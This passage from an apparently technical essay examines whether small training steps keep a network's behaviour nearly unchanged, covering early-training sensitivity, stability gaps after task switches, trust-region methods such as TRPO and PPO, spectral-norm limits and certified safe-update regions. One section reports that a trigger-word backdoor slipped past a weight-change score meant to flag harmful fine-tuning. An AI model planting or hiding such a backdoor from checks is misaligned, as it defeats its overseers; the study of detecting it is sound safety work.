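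Researchers took a set of models fine-tuned on the same data, MNLI, and selected the five that did best and the five that did worst on the word-overlap part of HANS. They then measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of these models in weight space. Lubana and colleagues summarise the results as showing that models without a straight low-loss path between them generalised differently and relied on different features of the text. Kwok and colleagues also conclude that randomness in fine-tuning alone can send language models into separate low-loss regions. Sharing a pretrained checkpoint therefore makes a straight low-loss path likely but does not guarantee it.

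There is less evidence of this kind for generative language models. The GPT-2 experiments in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* measured barriers in the loss, but models along a path with a low barrier may still refuse different requests or make different mistakes.

### Runs that part after a tiny change

If equally good networks can behave differently, it matters what decides which of them a training run produces. Early in training, almost anything can.

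Kwok and colleagues removed every source of randomness from training, so that two copies of a network with the same starting weights finished identical. They then disturbed one copy once, at a chosen moment, and let both finish. In the main experiments, they trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Some disturbances were random noise, and others followed the gradient of an extra batch of images, as an additional training step would. The researchers scaled each disturbance relative to the size of the network's starting weights.

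At the beginning of training, a disturbance of 0.01% or a change to a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished networks. The same disturbances had much less effect half a percent of the way through training, at about step 125. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the initial size of the weights, produced any barrier.

The finished networks were about equally accurate, so the disturbance did not make training fail. It also seems to have done more than reorder the hidden units. Reordering one network's units to match the other's did not lower the barrier, and the two networks' internal activations also differed. The researchers say a better search might find an order that removes the barrier, but they think this unlikely because their search does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights.

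A longer learning-rate warmup and a wider, shallower network each made training less sensitive to disturbances. Combining them helped more than either alone, but disturbances at the very start of training still caused barriers.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, used a disturbance of only 0.0000001. (They describe this as a norm that counts non-zero weights, but such a count must be a whole number, so they probably mean the Euclidean length.) They also measured output distance directly, as the share of test images that the two networks labelled differently. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a disturbance in the first 2,500 steps later produced a substantial barrier and a high rate of disagreement, while disturbances after that point had far less effect. For ResNet-20, they place the turning point between steps 100 and 500.

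This roughly agrees with the early change that Kwok and colleagues saw in the same architecture, but it comes sooner than the 2,000 steps that Frankle and colleagues reported. Frankle and colleagues gave the two copies different data orders until the end of training, which disturbs them at every step, while the later studies disturbed one copy once. A network may recover from a single disturbance well before it can withstand constant ones.

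Pretrained networks are much more stable, but more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT language model from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers. But on one of those tasks, QNLI, it also reached the highest accuracy, 91% compared with 84% for the earliest checkpoint. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B on school mathematics problems. Each result is an average over only two runs, and the researchers guess that the cause is overfitting to the pretraining data.

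The same experiments give another reason not to rely on weight distance. Pairs of image networks that ended further apart in weight space had higher barriers, but there was little or no such relation in the fine-tuned language models.

### One step now, or a different network later

The disturbance experiments test whether a small difference now leads to a different network later. Their results don't refute premise 2, the claim that a small weight change leaves behaviour almost unchanged, because that premise is only about the immediate effect of one step.

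A model with one weight shows how two runs with nearly equal starting weights can reach the same loss but give different answers. The model outputs w × x and is trained on the input 1 with the loss (w² − 1)²/4, which is zero when the output is 1 or −1. One run starts at w = 0.0000001 and the other at w = −0.0000001, both with a learning rate of 0.1. Near zero, each step multiplies the weight by about 1.1, so both outputs stay close to zero for more than a hundred steps. After about 200 steps, the first weight is near 1 and the second is near −1, so the two models give opposite answers to every nonzero input.

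No step in either run moved the weight by more than 0.04. A developer who compared neighbouring checkpoints would have found small changes throughout, and premise 2 would have held. But a developer who examined the first run and assumed the second would turn out the same would have been completely wrong.

Kwok and colleagues found the same separation in real networks. The barrier between the two copies was negligible immediately after the disturbance and grew over the rest of training. Its growth was not exponential, unlike in the early steps of the one-weight model, and they leave the reason to future work. The loss spikes in the K2-Horizon flagship are the other kind of evidence, because a few updates changed the loss of one network tenfold.

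Sensitivity to small differences therefore limits what we can infer about a repeat from a check of the original run, but it does not weaken a comparison between successive checkpoints of one run. Even a repeat with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order is rarely exact. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and in the 32-bit format each rounding can change a number by up to about 0.00000006 of its size, which is close to the size of the disturbance that Zhou and colleagues used. Kwok and colleagues had to force their hardware to calculate in a fixed order to make two runs match.

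A developer who finds a fault in the training data and retrains from random weights therefore needs to repeat the whole safety evaluation, even if the new run reaches the same loss. Restarting from a late checkpoint is safer, because the new run is more likely to reach the same low-loss region as the old one. But networks in the same region can still differ on particular inputs, and fine-tuned language models do not always stay in that region.

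A developer also cannot easily establish that a training recipe is safe on every run. Suppose that one run in ten produces a model with a dangerous behaviour that the loss does not reveal. The developer would need 29 full runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that behaviour at least once. That many runs is not feasible for a large language model, so the developer has to examine the particular network they mean to release.

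## The first steps after the training task changes

Developers train most language models in several stages, starting with general text and then perhaps moving to specialised documents, examples of following instructions, and tasks scored by reward. Each switch brings new data and often a new objective, so it is a likely place for premise 2 to fail.

Towards the end of a training stage, the average gradient for each weight is small because some examples would raise the weight and others would lower it, and these effects nearly cancel. The effects of new examples may not cancel. If the new examples all require a new answer format, for instance, most of them will push the same weights in the same direction, so the gradient will be large and concentrated in a few directions.

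### Adam's first step

The usual optimizer, Adam, can add to the problem because its steps depend on running averages of the slope and of its square. If a developer starts the new stage with fresh averages, the first slope g is the only one in either of them. After Adam's start-up correction the two averages are exactly g and g², so the weight moves by

−η × g / (√(g²) + ε) ≈ −η × (sign of g)

The size of the slope cancels out, so a weight with a slope of 1 moves by η and a weight with a slope of 0.000001 moves by 0.99η. Only slopes close to ε, which is 0.00000001 by default, make the move noticeably shorter.

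Later steps are usually shorter because slopes from different batches partly cancel in the first average. If the slopes for a weight are pure noise around zero, the weight typically moves by about 0.23η in a later step, less than a quarter of its first move. The first step also moves almost every weight, including those that hardly matter to the new task.

Keeping the old averages is also risky. *STABLE* (2026), which proposes a new optimizer, attributes some abrupt changes at a task switch to Adam still scaling its updates to suit the previous task. When a large slope follows many tiny ones, as in the earlier example of a rare word, Adam can move a weight by about 3η.

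The standard precaution is warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises over the first steps. If it rises evenly to 0.0001 over 100 steps, the first step moves each weight by 0.000001, and the averages contain about a hundred slopes by the time the rate reaches its full value. Warm-up shortens the early steps, but they can still point in a harmful direction.

### The stability gap

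Performance can also drop abruptly after a task switch without Adam. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained small image classifiers on a series of tasks using gradient descent with momentum. To limit forgetting, they stored some examples from earlier tasks and mixed them into every batch. They tested the networks after every training step, rather than at the end of each task as is usual in this field.

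In one experiment, a network learned 100 categories of image in 20 successive tasks. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy it reached on each earlier task after learning it averaged only 0.5%. Accuracy was tested at every training step, and the largest drop within ten consecutive tests averaged 57 percentage points. Accuracy then partly recovered before training on the new task ended. De Lange and colleagues call this temporary loss the stability gap, and found that it grows as the tasks become less alike.

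Less frequent tests missed some of the loss. The average low point was 1.4% when tests were run every 10 steps, 3.1% at every 100, and 3.6% at every 1,000. Even 3.6% is far below 32.9%, perhaps because the run had 19 switches and the measure uses the worst result for each task. A developer who switches tasks only once has fewer chances to catch the drop.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows why a gap can appear even when the old data stays in the batch. The model outputs u on the old task, where the target is 0, and u + v on the new task, where the target is 1. Both weights start at 0, so the old task is already solved. Training uses half the squared error on each task, with a learning rate of η = 0.1.

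1. At first the old example has a slope of zero, because its error is zero. The new example pushes both weights up equally.
2. By step 8, u has reached 0.29, so the answer to the old task is wrong. The old example now pushes u back down.
3. The second weight gradually takes over the new task. After 100 steps u is below 0.01, and in the end u is 0 and v is 1, which solves both tasks.

The combined loss falls at every step. A developer who watched only that loss, or compared only the start and end of training, would not see that the model had failed at the old task in between.

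Similarly, *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reports pronounced stability gaps with both momentum and Adam, even when training continued on all the old data. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch and Sabatelli, 2026) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where researchers had mostly measured performance only at task boundaries or after training had settled. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a much smaller temporary drop when the weight on new examples starts at zero and rises over time than when the switch is abrupt.

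### Speech models that failed within ten steps

The same thing can happen in large pretrained models. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three speech recognition models on five Chinese dialects. Each run used AdamW for 391 steps, with a constant learning rate and no warm-up. The study measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript, and examined every checkpoint from step 1 to step 10.

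| Learning rate | FireRed-LLM | Qwen3-ASR | MiMo-Audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | Smooth improvement | Mild rise in errors, worst at step 4, then recovery | Mild rise in errors, worst at step 5, then recovery |
| 0.0001 | Collapse, worst at step 5, then recovery | Collapse, worst at step 3, then recovery | Collapse without recovery |
| 0.001 | Lasting failure | Lasting failure | Lasting failure |

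Wang and colleagues looked for the worst step only between steps 2 and 9, so the table lists no step for the runs that never recovered. The temporary failures were severe. At step 3, with a learning rate of 0.0001, Qwen3-ASR transcribed an unrelated Hakka sentence as the words for "today" and "only" repeatedly, with an error rate of 200%. Three steps at that rate can move a weight by only about 0.0003. The loss on held-out dialect speech gave some sign of the failure but little indication of how bad it was or when it ended.

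The runs for each model started from the same weights and used the same random seed, so the first gradient should have been the same at every learning rate. Yet FireRed-LLM improved smoothly at 0.00001 and collapsed at 0.0001, which is good evidence that the size of the early steps matters. The gradients from the five dialects were similar at first and soon became almost perpendicular in the runs that ended well, as one would expect if new data first pushes the weights in a shared direction.

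Warm-up gave mixed results. In three runs, the researchers raised the learning rate over the first 2% of training, which is only about eight steps. This largely prevented the collapse in FireRed-LLM at a learning rate of 0.0001 but only delayed and reduced it in Qwen3-ASR. With Qwen3-ASR at 0.00001, the early loss of accuracy on standard Mandarin came later and was larger than without warm-up. Final error rates were similar with and without warm-up. A longer warm-up might have worked better.

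A gentler start avoided the collapse. The researchers gave a fresh copy of the model the averages that Adam had collected over ten steps of an ordinary run. For the next thirty steps, they scaled the copy's updates to an eighth of their usual size, using the ordinary run's updates at first and then increasingly the copy's own. The updates returned to full scale over another thirty steps. The test changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them helped. The copy's Mandarin still gradually worsened later in training, to about the level where the ordinary run had settled.

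### One update on a new objective

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) found that two checkpoints can do equally well on a task but respond very differently to the next stage of training. In one set of experiments, Sheikh used different methods to train copies of a language model on an arithmetic puzzle. Each copy then began a new stage with fresh optimizer averages and a learning rate of 0.0003. The new stage rewarded giving only the answer to short programming puzzles, without reasoning first. The table gives each copy's loss on the first batch, before any update, and on the second batch, after one update. The batches were the same for every copy.

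| Earlier training on the arithmetic puzzle | First batch | Second batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.45 | 8.06 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.46 | 7.89 |
| 6,400 solutions, each seen about once | 10.43 | 7.74 |
| 579 correct solutions, about 3 times each | 10.82 | 8.69 |
| 579 solutions, about 8 times each | 10.35 | 19.50 |
| 579 correct solutions, about 8 times each | 11.77 | 26.91 |
| 579 correct solutions from another run, about 8 times each | 12.90 | 13.12 |

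The three checkpoints that had seen the same few hundred solutions about eight times were the fragile ones. In the table, loss rose by factors of 1.9 and 2.3 for two of them and barely rose for the last, although Sheikh describes their loss as more than doubling. All three did badly at the arithmetic puzzle afterwards. The score of the checkpoint with the largest jump in loss fell from 61.7% to 45.1% after two updates and to 3.1% after twenty.

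The jump also depended on the learning rate and the new task. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the first two drilled checkpoints had losses of 12.4 and 15.9 on the second batch, compared with about 8.4 for the others. When the new stage used ordinary instructions, there was no jump, though the drilled skill still gradually declined.

In a larger experiment on competition mathematics, a drilled model and one that had seen each solution once both solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained both on instructions. The drilled model lost 13 points more than the other after sixty updates at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 36 points more after twenty updates at 0.0003. The larger steps therefore did more harm, even though there were fewer of them and the learning rates summed over all updates to the same total.

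The harsher stage cut the drilled model's accuracy to 59.3%, but a single update on new reasoning examples raised it to 84.7%. This is one of the clearest counterexamples to premise 2. The ability had evidently survived in some form, but a developer who tested the model between the two stages would have had no reason to think so.

A model that trained on the same problems but saw a new correct solution each time did not become fragile, so the cause was the repeated text rather than the small number of problems. It is still unclear why repetition has this effect. Sheikh suggests, among other untested explanations, that it makes the trained weights more sensitive to any later change.

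### Evidence of gradual change

Other studies give a calmer picture of fine-tuning, and the gradual growth of emergent misalignment in most runs fits it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on mixtures of harmless examples and examples of complying with harmful requests. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and compared the difference with two references. One was the average change from purely harmful training, and the other was the average change from harmless and refusal training. If the best match to a checkpoint's change is a × harmful reference + b × other reference, its score is

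a / (a + b)

The share of harmful examples ranged from 0% to 100%, and the rank correlation between that share and the score was 0.986 to 0.992, depending on the model. When the researchers kept the harmful requests but trained the model to refuse them, the score stayed much lower, so the score depends on what the training rewarded as well as on the topic.

"Continuous" here means that checkpoints line up in order of their proportion of harmful data. Each checkpoint comes from the end of a separate 100-step run, so the order could be the same even if the model had changed abruptly at step 3 of every run. Bao and colleagues also followed 60 runs over time, with checkpoints at steps 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200. The score and the success rate of attacks on the model rose and fell together in 46 of the runs, but the median correlation within a run was only 0.52.

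The score can also miss a dangerous change. The researchers trained models to give toxic answers whenever a trigger word appeared. With enough training examples of this kind, the trigger worked more than 99% of the time, while fewer than 1% of answers to ordinary prompts were toxic. A model with a trigger got a higher score than a clean one in only 23% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. Adding a reference made from other models with the same trigger raised that figure to 72%.

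In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights on helpful answers, harmless answers or both, and saved a checkpoint every five steps up to step 50. For each checkpoint, they treated the model's activations on 250 prompts as a cloud of points and measured how its clusters and loops changed. The cloud changed fastest within about the first 20 steps and then settled. Repeated runs on three of the models gave no sign that this fast early change depended on which kind of answer the model was learning, which suggests that the start of fine-tuning itself caused it.

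Refusal of harmful requests stayed at about 2% to 3% in three of the four models. In the fourth, the only one with earlier instruction training, it rose to between 8% and 40%. But Malhotra and colleagues measured refusal on only 60 prompts, so 2% to 3% means one or two refusals, and a rate that low has almost no room to fall. The change in next-token probabilities between checkpoints, a more sensitive measure, peaked at the same time as the internal change or one checkpoint later, so the models' outputs did change early, even where refusal barely changed.

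The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they could detect different things:

| Study | Checks after the switch | What it measured | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Lange and colleagues | Every step | Accuracy on old tasks | Changes that leave accuracy the same |
| Wang and colleagues | Every step at first | Errors in transcripts | Changes in anything but speech recognition |
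| Sheikh | Loss at every step, accuracy after 2 and 20 | Loss on the new task, accuracy on the old | Changes in conduct |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Every 5 steps to step 50 | Activations, next-token probabilities, refusals | Failures that last under 5 steps, small changes in refusal |
| Bao and colleagues | Steps 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 | Direction of weight change, success of attacks | Anything that ends before step 10 |

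The studies that checked the model most often found the sudden failures, but they measured abilities. The two that measured refusal or harmful compliance checked less often or used few prompts. None of these studies tested at every step whether a model's safety training fails briefly after the task changes, as its speech recognition can.

### Where to place the checks

A guarantee about one step becomes much weaker over hundreds of steps, because small changes add up. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 250 steps in the same direction move a weight by 0.025, more than the typical size of an entry in the 4,096-wide matrix from earlier.

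Two checkpoints can be similar even if the model behaved differently between them. If a model fails at step 3 after the task changes and recovers by step 10, the failure will not appear in checkpoints saved at steps 0 and 250. Saving checkpoints twice as often would not help, because the first new one would be at step 125.

A temporary failure may be harmless if nobody uses the model until it has recovered. It matters more when an agent acts in the world while it learns, or when a developer releases a model after fine-tuning it for only a few steps. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the incoming data could cause such failures on purpose. Recovery may also be partial. After the collapse at 0.0001, Qwen3-ASR learned the dialects well but stayed worse at Mandarin than before.

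A developer can cover this period with only ten checkpoints by testing at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 512. These tests will catch any measurable failure that lasts until at least twice the step at which it began, such as one that runs from step 3 to step 10. The developer can switch to evenly spaced tests later in the stage, when slow drift is the greater concern.

Sheikh's results also suggest a test before the new stage begins. The developer would take one trial update, measure the loss on the next batch, and discard the update. Across ten checkpoints, that loss had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the accuracy lost by the twentieth update, compared with 0.26 for the loss before any update. The checkpoints fell into a few distinct groups, so the correlation may overstate how well the test works. The developer would also need healthy checkpoints for comparison, because one of the drilled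 models lost nearly all its accuracy after its loss rose by less than 2%.

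## Limiting the change in function directly

A trial update reveals a harmful step only after training has taken it. Some training methods try to rule such steps out in advance, and the best established of them limit how far a step may move the network's outputs. The limit is called a trust region. It requires a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

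KL = sum over all options of old probability × ln(old probability / new probability)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and has no upper limit. If a model has two possible answers and the probability of one falls from 99% to 80%, the divergence is 0.18.

For a continuous quantity, the divergence uses an integral instead of a sum. Suppose an agent steers by drawing an angle from a bell curve whose mean is set by the network. If the mean moves by m and the standard deviation stays at σ, the divergence is m²/(2σ²). When σ is 1, a move of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005, and the old and new curves overlap almost completely. When σ is 0.01, the same move gives a divergence of 50. The curves are then ten standard deviations apart, and the agent practically never picks the angles it picked before.

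For a small weight change Δ, the divergence has a simple approximate form:

KL ≈ ½ × Δᵀ F Δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight. It plays the same role for the output distribution as the Hessian does for the loss, so its large eigenvalues mark the directions in which a small step changes the probabilities most. If the mean in the steering example is the only weight, F is 1/σ², which is 1 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. A limit of 0.005 then allows a step of 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. A fixed learning rate does not adjust the step in this way. The formula is reliable only close to the current weights. Also, for a billion weights, F would have 10¹⁸ entries, which is too many to write out in full.

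### The TRPO bound

Trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. Its theory concerns a policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The bound is stated in terms of total variation distance, the measure that Schaul and colleagues used for policy churn: half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If D is the largest such distance in any situation, then

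change in expected reward ≥ estimated gain − 2ξγ/(1 − γ)² × D²

The estimated gain is calculated from situations the old policy reached, with each action reweighted by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it. This ignores the other situations the new policy will reach, and the subtracted term covers the resulting error. In that term, ξ is the most that any single action can gain or lose compared with the old policy's average, and γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, the subtracted term is about 0.02 when D is 0.001 and about 2 when D is 0.01. Limiting KL also limits D, because D² is never more than half the largest KL.

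*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts the bound to language models, which earn one reward for a whole response. For responses of up to T tokens, the subtracted term becomes 2ξT(T − 1) × D², where ξ is now the largest possible reward. With 1,000 tokens, ξ = 1 and D = 0.01, the term is about 200, although the reward can't fall by more than 2. To reduce the term to 0.01, the update couldn't change the next-token distribution by more than 0.00007 in any context.

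They also prove a second version, which subtracts 4ξ times the total variation distance, summed over each response and averaged over the old model's responses. Suppose the new model differs from the old one in only one context, where its behaviour is completely different, and one response in a thousand reaches that context. The first version then subtracts about 2 million, and the second subtracts 0.004.

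The second version can never prove that a step raises the reward, because the estimated gain is at most half of what it subtracts. It is more useful for limiting harm. By similar reasoning, the share of harmful responses can rise by at most the averaged total, which is 0.1 percentage points in this example. This limit holds only if the prompts keep coming from the same source in the same proportions.

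### What an average leaves out

TRPO's theory uses the largest KL divergence in any situation, but in practice the algorithm limits the average over the situations it has sampled. This average can be far below the maximum. If an input occurs once in a million times and the divergence there is 5, it adds 0.000005 to the average, which is negligible against a plausible limit of 0.01. Yet a divergence of 5 can reduce the probability of an answer from 100% to 0.7%.

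Bounding the average divergence does limit how common large changes can be. If the average is at most 0.01, at most 0.2% of inputs can have a divergence of 5 or more. But a model that answers a billion requests could still have a divergence that large on up to two million of them. The once-in-a-million input would come up about a thousand times, and an attacker who finds it can use it as often as they like.

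A limit on each step also fails to limit the total change. If the mean in the steering example moves by 0.1 in the same direction for 100 steps, with σ = 1, each step has a divergence of 0.005, and these add up to 0.5. But divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the divergence between the first policy and the last is 50. As with slow drift between checkpoints, the remedy is a second limit, on the divergence from a fixed reference model.

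### What PPO's clipping enforces

TRPO is expensive for large networks, and most developers who train language models by reinforcement learning use a cheaper method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), or one of its variants. PPO looks only at the token the model actually chose. It computes the ratio

r = new probability of the token / old probability of the token

and an advantage, which is positive if the response did better than expected and negative if it did worse. Training normally raises r × advantage. PPO replaces this with the smaller of r × advantage and the same product with r clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. Once a well-rewarded token has become more than 20% likelier than before, making it likelier still brings no benefit. As *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes it, clipping switches off that token's gradient.

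Switching off a gradient is much weaker than enforcing a limit. It does not pull the token's probability back, and because all tokens share the same weights, the gradients from other tokens can push it further out. Clipping also has no effect on the first step after the model generates new responses, because the old and new models are still the same and every ratio is 1. That step can be any size. If training takes only one step per batch of responses, clipping never acts, except as a result of numerical discrepancies.

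Even for later steps, the ratio r is a poor measure of how much the distribution has changed. The total variation distance is half the average distance between r and 1, taken over the tokens that the old model might choose. PPO uses only one sampled token per position, so *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calls PPO's limit a bound on a noisy single-sample proxy. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808, which is inside the usual range, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although only 1% of the probability has moved.

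DPPO replaces the ratio in the test with an estimate of the divergence. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the chosen token's probability. *BandPO* (2026) keeps the ratio but derives its allowed range from a limit on divergence, so the range depends on how likely the token was. For example, if no token's probability may change by more than 0.1, the ratio for a token at 0.99 can fall only to about 0.9, while the ratio for a token at 0.0001 can rise to about 1,000.

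For safety, the extra freedom for unlikely tokens has drawbacks as well as benefits. If the token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 begins a dangerous action, that action becomes a hundred times more common. The KL divergence is only about 0.009, so a trust region would probably allow the change. DPPO's simple estimate can also miss changes among the tokens the model didn't choose. If the chosen token stays at 0.5 while the other half of the probability moves from one alternative to another, the estimate is 0 even though the true distance is 0.5.

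The experiments show that a very low learning rate does not remove the need for a limit on outputs. Learning rates in this kind of training are often around 0.000001. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should have approached a perfect score. DPPO did, but the methods without a trust region collapsed. Most of the damage came from a few changes, at most 0.5% of the total, in which a token from a badly rewarded response fell in probability by more than 0.5, for example from 0.9 to 0.3. Blocking only those changes kept training stable, but blocking only drops of more than 0.8 did not.

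A limit of 0.5 may keep training stable, in the sense that the reward keeps rising, but it allows a single update to change the model's usual answer. In larger experiments, a 30-billion-weight model learned faster and more stably with DPPO than with the methods it was compared with. But the measures were again mostly reward and mathematics scores, which don't show that the model's other behaviour stayed the same.

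The same experiments showed that the choice of reference point matters. Developers often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. When Qi and colleagues measured divergence from the training program's probabilities instead of those of the program that generated the responses, a previously stable run collapsed. Developers should therefore limit divergence from the probabilities of the program that generated the responses.

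### Limits on each layer's change

A trust region measures outputs on sampled inputs. Another approach limits how much an update to each weight matrix can change the signal passing through it, and this limit holds for every input. The natural measure is the update's spectral norm. In the earlier 4,096-wide matrix, an Adam update that moved every entry by 0.0001 could have a spectral norm anywhere from about 0.013 to 0.41, depending on the pattern of signs.

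Muon, a newer optimizer, removes most of this uncertainty. A matrix can stretch vectors by different factors in different directions. Muon takes the update that ordinary training with momentum would make and adjusts it so that these factors are about equal. As Newhouse and colleagues explain, the learning rate is then an upper limit on the update's spectral norm, provided that the approximation Muon uses never overshoots. Under that condition, one update at a learning rate of 0.013 changes the matrix's output by at most 1.3% of the input vector's length. Spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, the update still has a Euclidean norm of 0.83, twice that of Adam's update.

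Even limited updates add up over training, so Newhouse and colleagues also limit the weight matrices themselves. Ordinary weight decay already does this when combined with Muon. If w is the spectral norm, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the norm after each step is at most w × (1 − λη) + η, so it cannot grow once it reaches 1/λ. A decay of 0.1 keeps the norm from growing past 10. Stricter methods rescale the whole matrix after each step or shrink only its largest stretching factors. Newhouse and colleagues prove that shrinking only the largest factors can hold the norm to a chosen limit under Muon, but they have no such proof for AdamW.

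Limiting the layers separately is not enough in an ordinary network, because the changes multiply from layer to layer. Even with skip connections, a layer that adds a full-strength correction to its input can double a disturbance, and ten such layers can multiply it by 1,024. Newhouse and colleagues avoid this with an architecture from earlier work on the modular norm, which measures a change to a whole network by combining suitably scaled norms of its layers. In a network of N layers, each layer outputs

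(N − 1)/N × input + 1/N × correction

Suppose each correction multiplies its input by one matrix, every such matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 before and after the step, and no signal is longer than 1. If every matrix changes by 0.01 in spectral norm, each layer adds at most 0.01/N to the error, and no later layer magnifies it. The output therefore moves by at most 0.01, regardless of depth. Premise 2 requires this kind of guarantee, which holds for every input that meets the size limit.

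This strict limit of 1 hurt performance, holding the earlier 145-million-weight language model to 21% accuracy. When Newhouse and colleagues raised the limit to 8, accuracy reached 36.5%, but the bound on how far a change in the input could move the output rose from 10 to 10¹¹⁰. To match the ordinary model, they needed a limit of 16 and four times as much training text, which produced the bound of 10²⁶⁴ mentioned earlier.

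Smaller tasks allow much tighter bounds. A transformer with about 2 million weights, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. On CIFAR-10 images, a network with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of one trained with AdamW whose bound was 7,618.8, and its accuracy fell more slowly when the researchers altered the images to mislead it. These bounds, too, limit how much the output can change when the input changes. Newhouse and colleagues attribute part of the gap at larger scale to loose bounds and suggest that a different architecture, or something better than a global bound, could help. They also hypothesise, but have not tested, that enforced bounds would prevent loss spikes in very large models.

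### Certified regions

A developer may only need the updated model to keep meeting a requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task, even if its outputs change. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region of weight space in which every choice of weights meets that requirement.

They write the requirement as a score φ that should be low, for example one minus the accuracy, and a limit δ. A locally invariant domain is a connected set of weights that contains the current ones and in which every member satisfies

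average of φ over the task's inputs ≤ δ

If training never leaves this certified region, the requirement holds after every update, regardless of which optimizer is used, how many steps training takes or whether somebody tampered with the new data. The region doesn't have to be small, so this approach doesn't rely on premise 2.

The region has to contain the starting model, so that model must already meet the requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat this as unavoidable, because a guarantee for every possible dataset has to cover an empty one, which leaves the model unchanged. A region that contains only the current weights satisfies the definition but allows no learning, so the aim is to find the largest region possible.

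A network with two weights shows what such a region looks like. It computes

v × relu(w × x)

and the requirement is that the output at x = 1 stays above 1. At w = 2 and v = 1, the output is 2. If each weight may move by up to r, the worst case is that both fall by r, which gives (2 − r) × (1 − r). This stays above 1 as long as r is less than 0.382, so each weight may move by just under 0.38 in either direction.

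If training moves both weights down by 0.3, to w = 1.7 and v = 0.7, the output is 1.19, which still meets the requirement. But the margin above the requirement has shrunk from 1 to 0.19. The condition is now (1.7 − r) × (0.7 − r) > 1, so r can be only about 0.08. The lowest corner of the new square is the same point as before, w ≈ 1.62 and v ≈ 0.62, so recomputing the region does not let the weights go any lower in that direction. Recomputing does help if training first increases the margin. At w = 3 and v = 1, each weight could move by almost 0.59.

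### Boxes and interval bounds

Finding the largest region is intractable if it can have any shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to simple shapes. The method they work out uses boxes, or orthotopes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. They also mention zonotopes, which are built from a centre and a list of directions, with a limit on movement along each direction. The directions can be slanted, so a zonotope can allow a combination of changes that a box would forbid. In the example, w = 4 and v = 0.3 give a safe output of 1.2, but any box containing both this point and w = 2, v = 1 would also contain w = 2, v = 0.3, which is unsafe.

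The method checks a box using interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take for any weights in the box. With r = 0.38, w lies between 1.62 and 2.38, so the hidden unit does too. Multiplying by v, which lies between 0.62 and 1.38, puts the output between 1.004 and 3.28, so the requirement holds for the whole box. The check takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

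The intervals are exact here but often too wide in larger networks. Suppose a hidden unit's value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and two later units each copy it. The difference between the copies is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and puts the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. Wider layers contain more such connections, and each later layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. The guarantee still holds, but the box has to be smaller than necessary.

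The search for a large box balances size against the requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use the expression

size of box + λ × (δ − worst-case score in the box)

and adjust two things in turn, an approach known as primal-dual optimisation:

1. They change the limits of the box to increase the whole expression.
2. They raise λ if the worst-case score exceeds δ, which makes violations count for more, and lower it towards zero if there is room to spare.

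Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses a smooth substitute, the average probability of the correct answer. A final check then computes a guaranteed minimum for the real accuracy. In the two-weight example, a search that maximised area would let w move by about 0.58 and v by about 0.29, which gives about a sixth more area than the largest square.

The search tends to give the most room to weights that hardly affect the output, so the largest box is not always the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that boxes from early in the search left more room to learn the next task. They therefore save several boxes during the search and certify each one.

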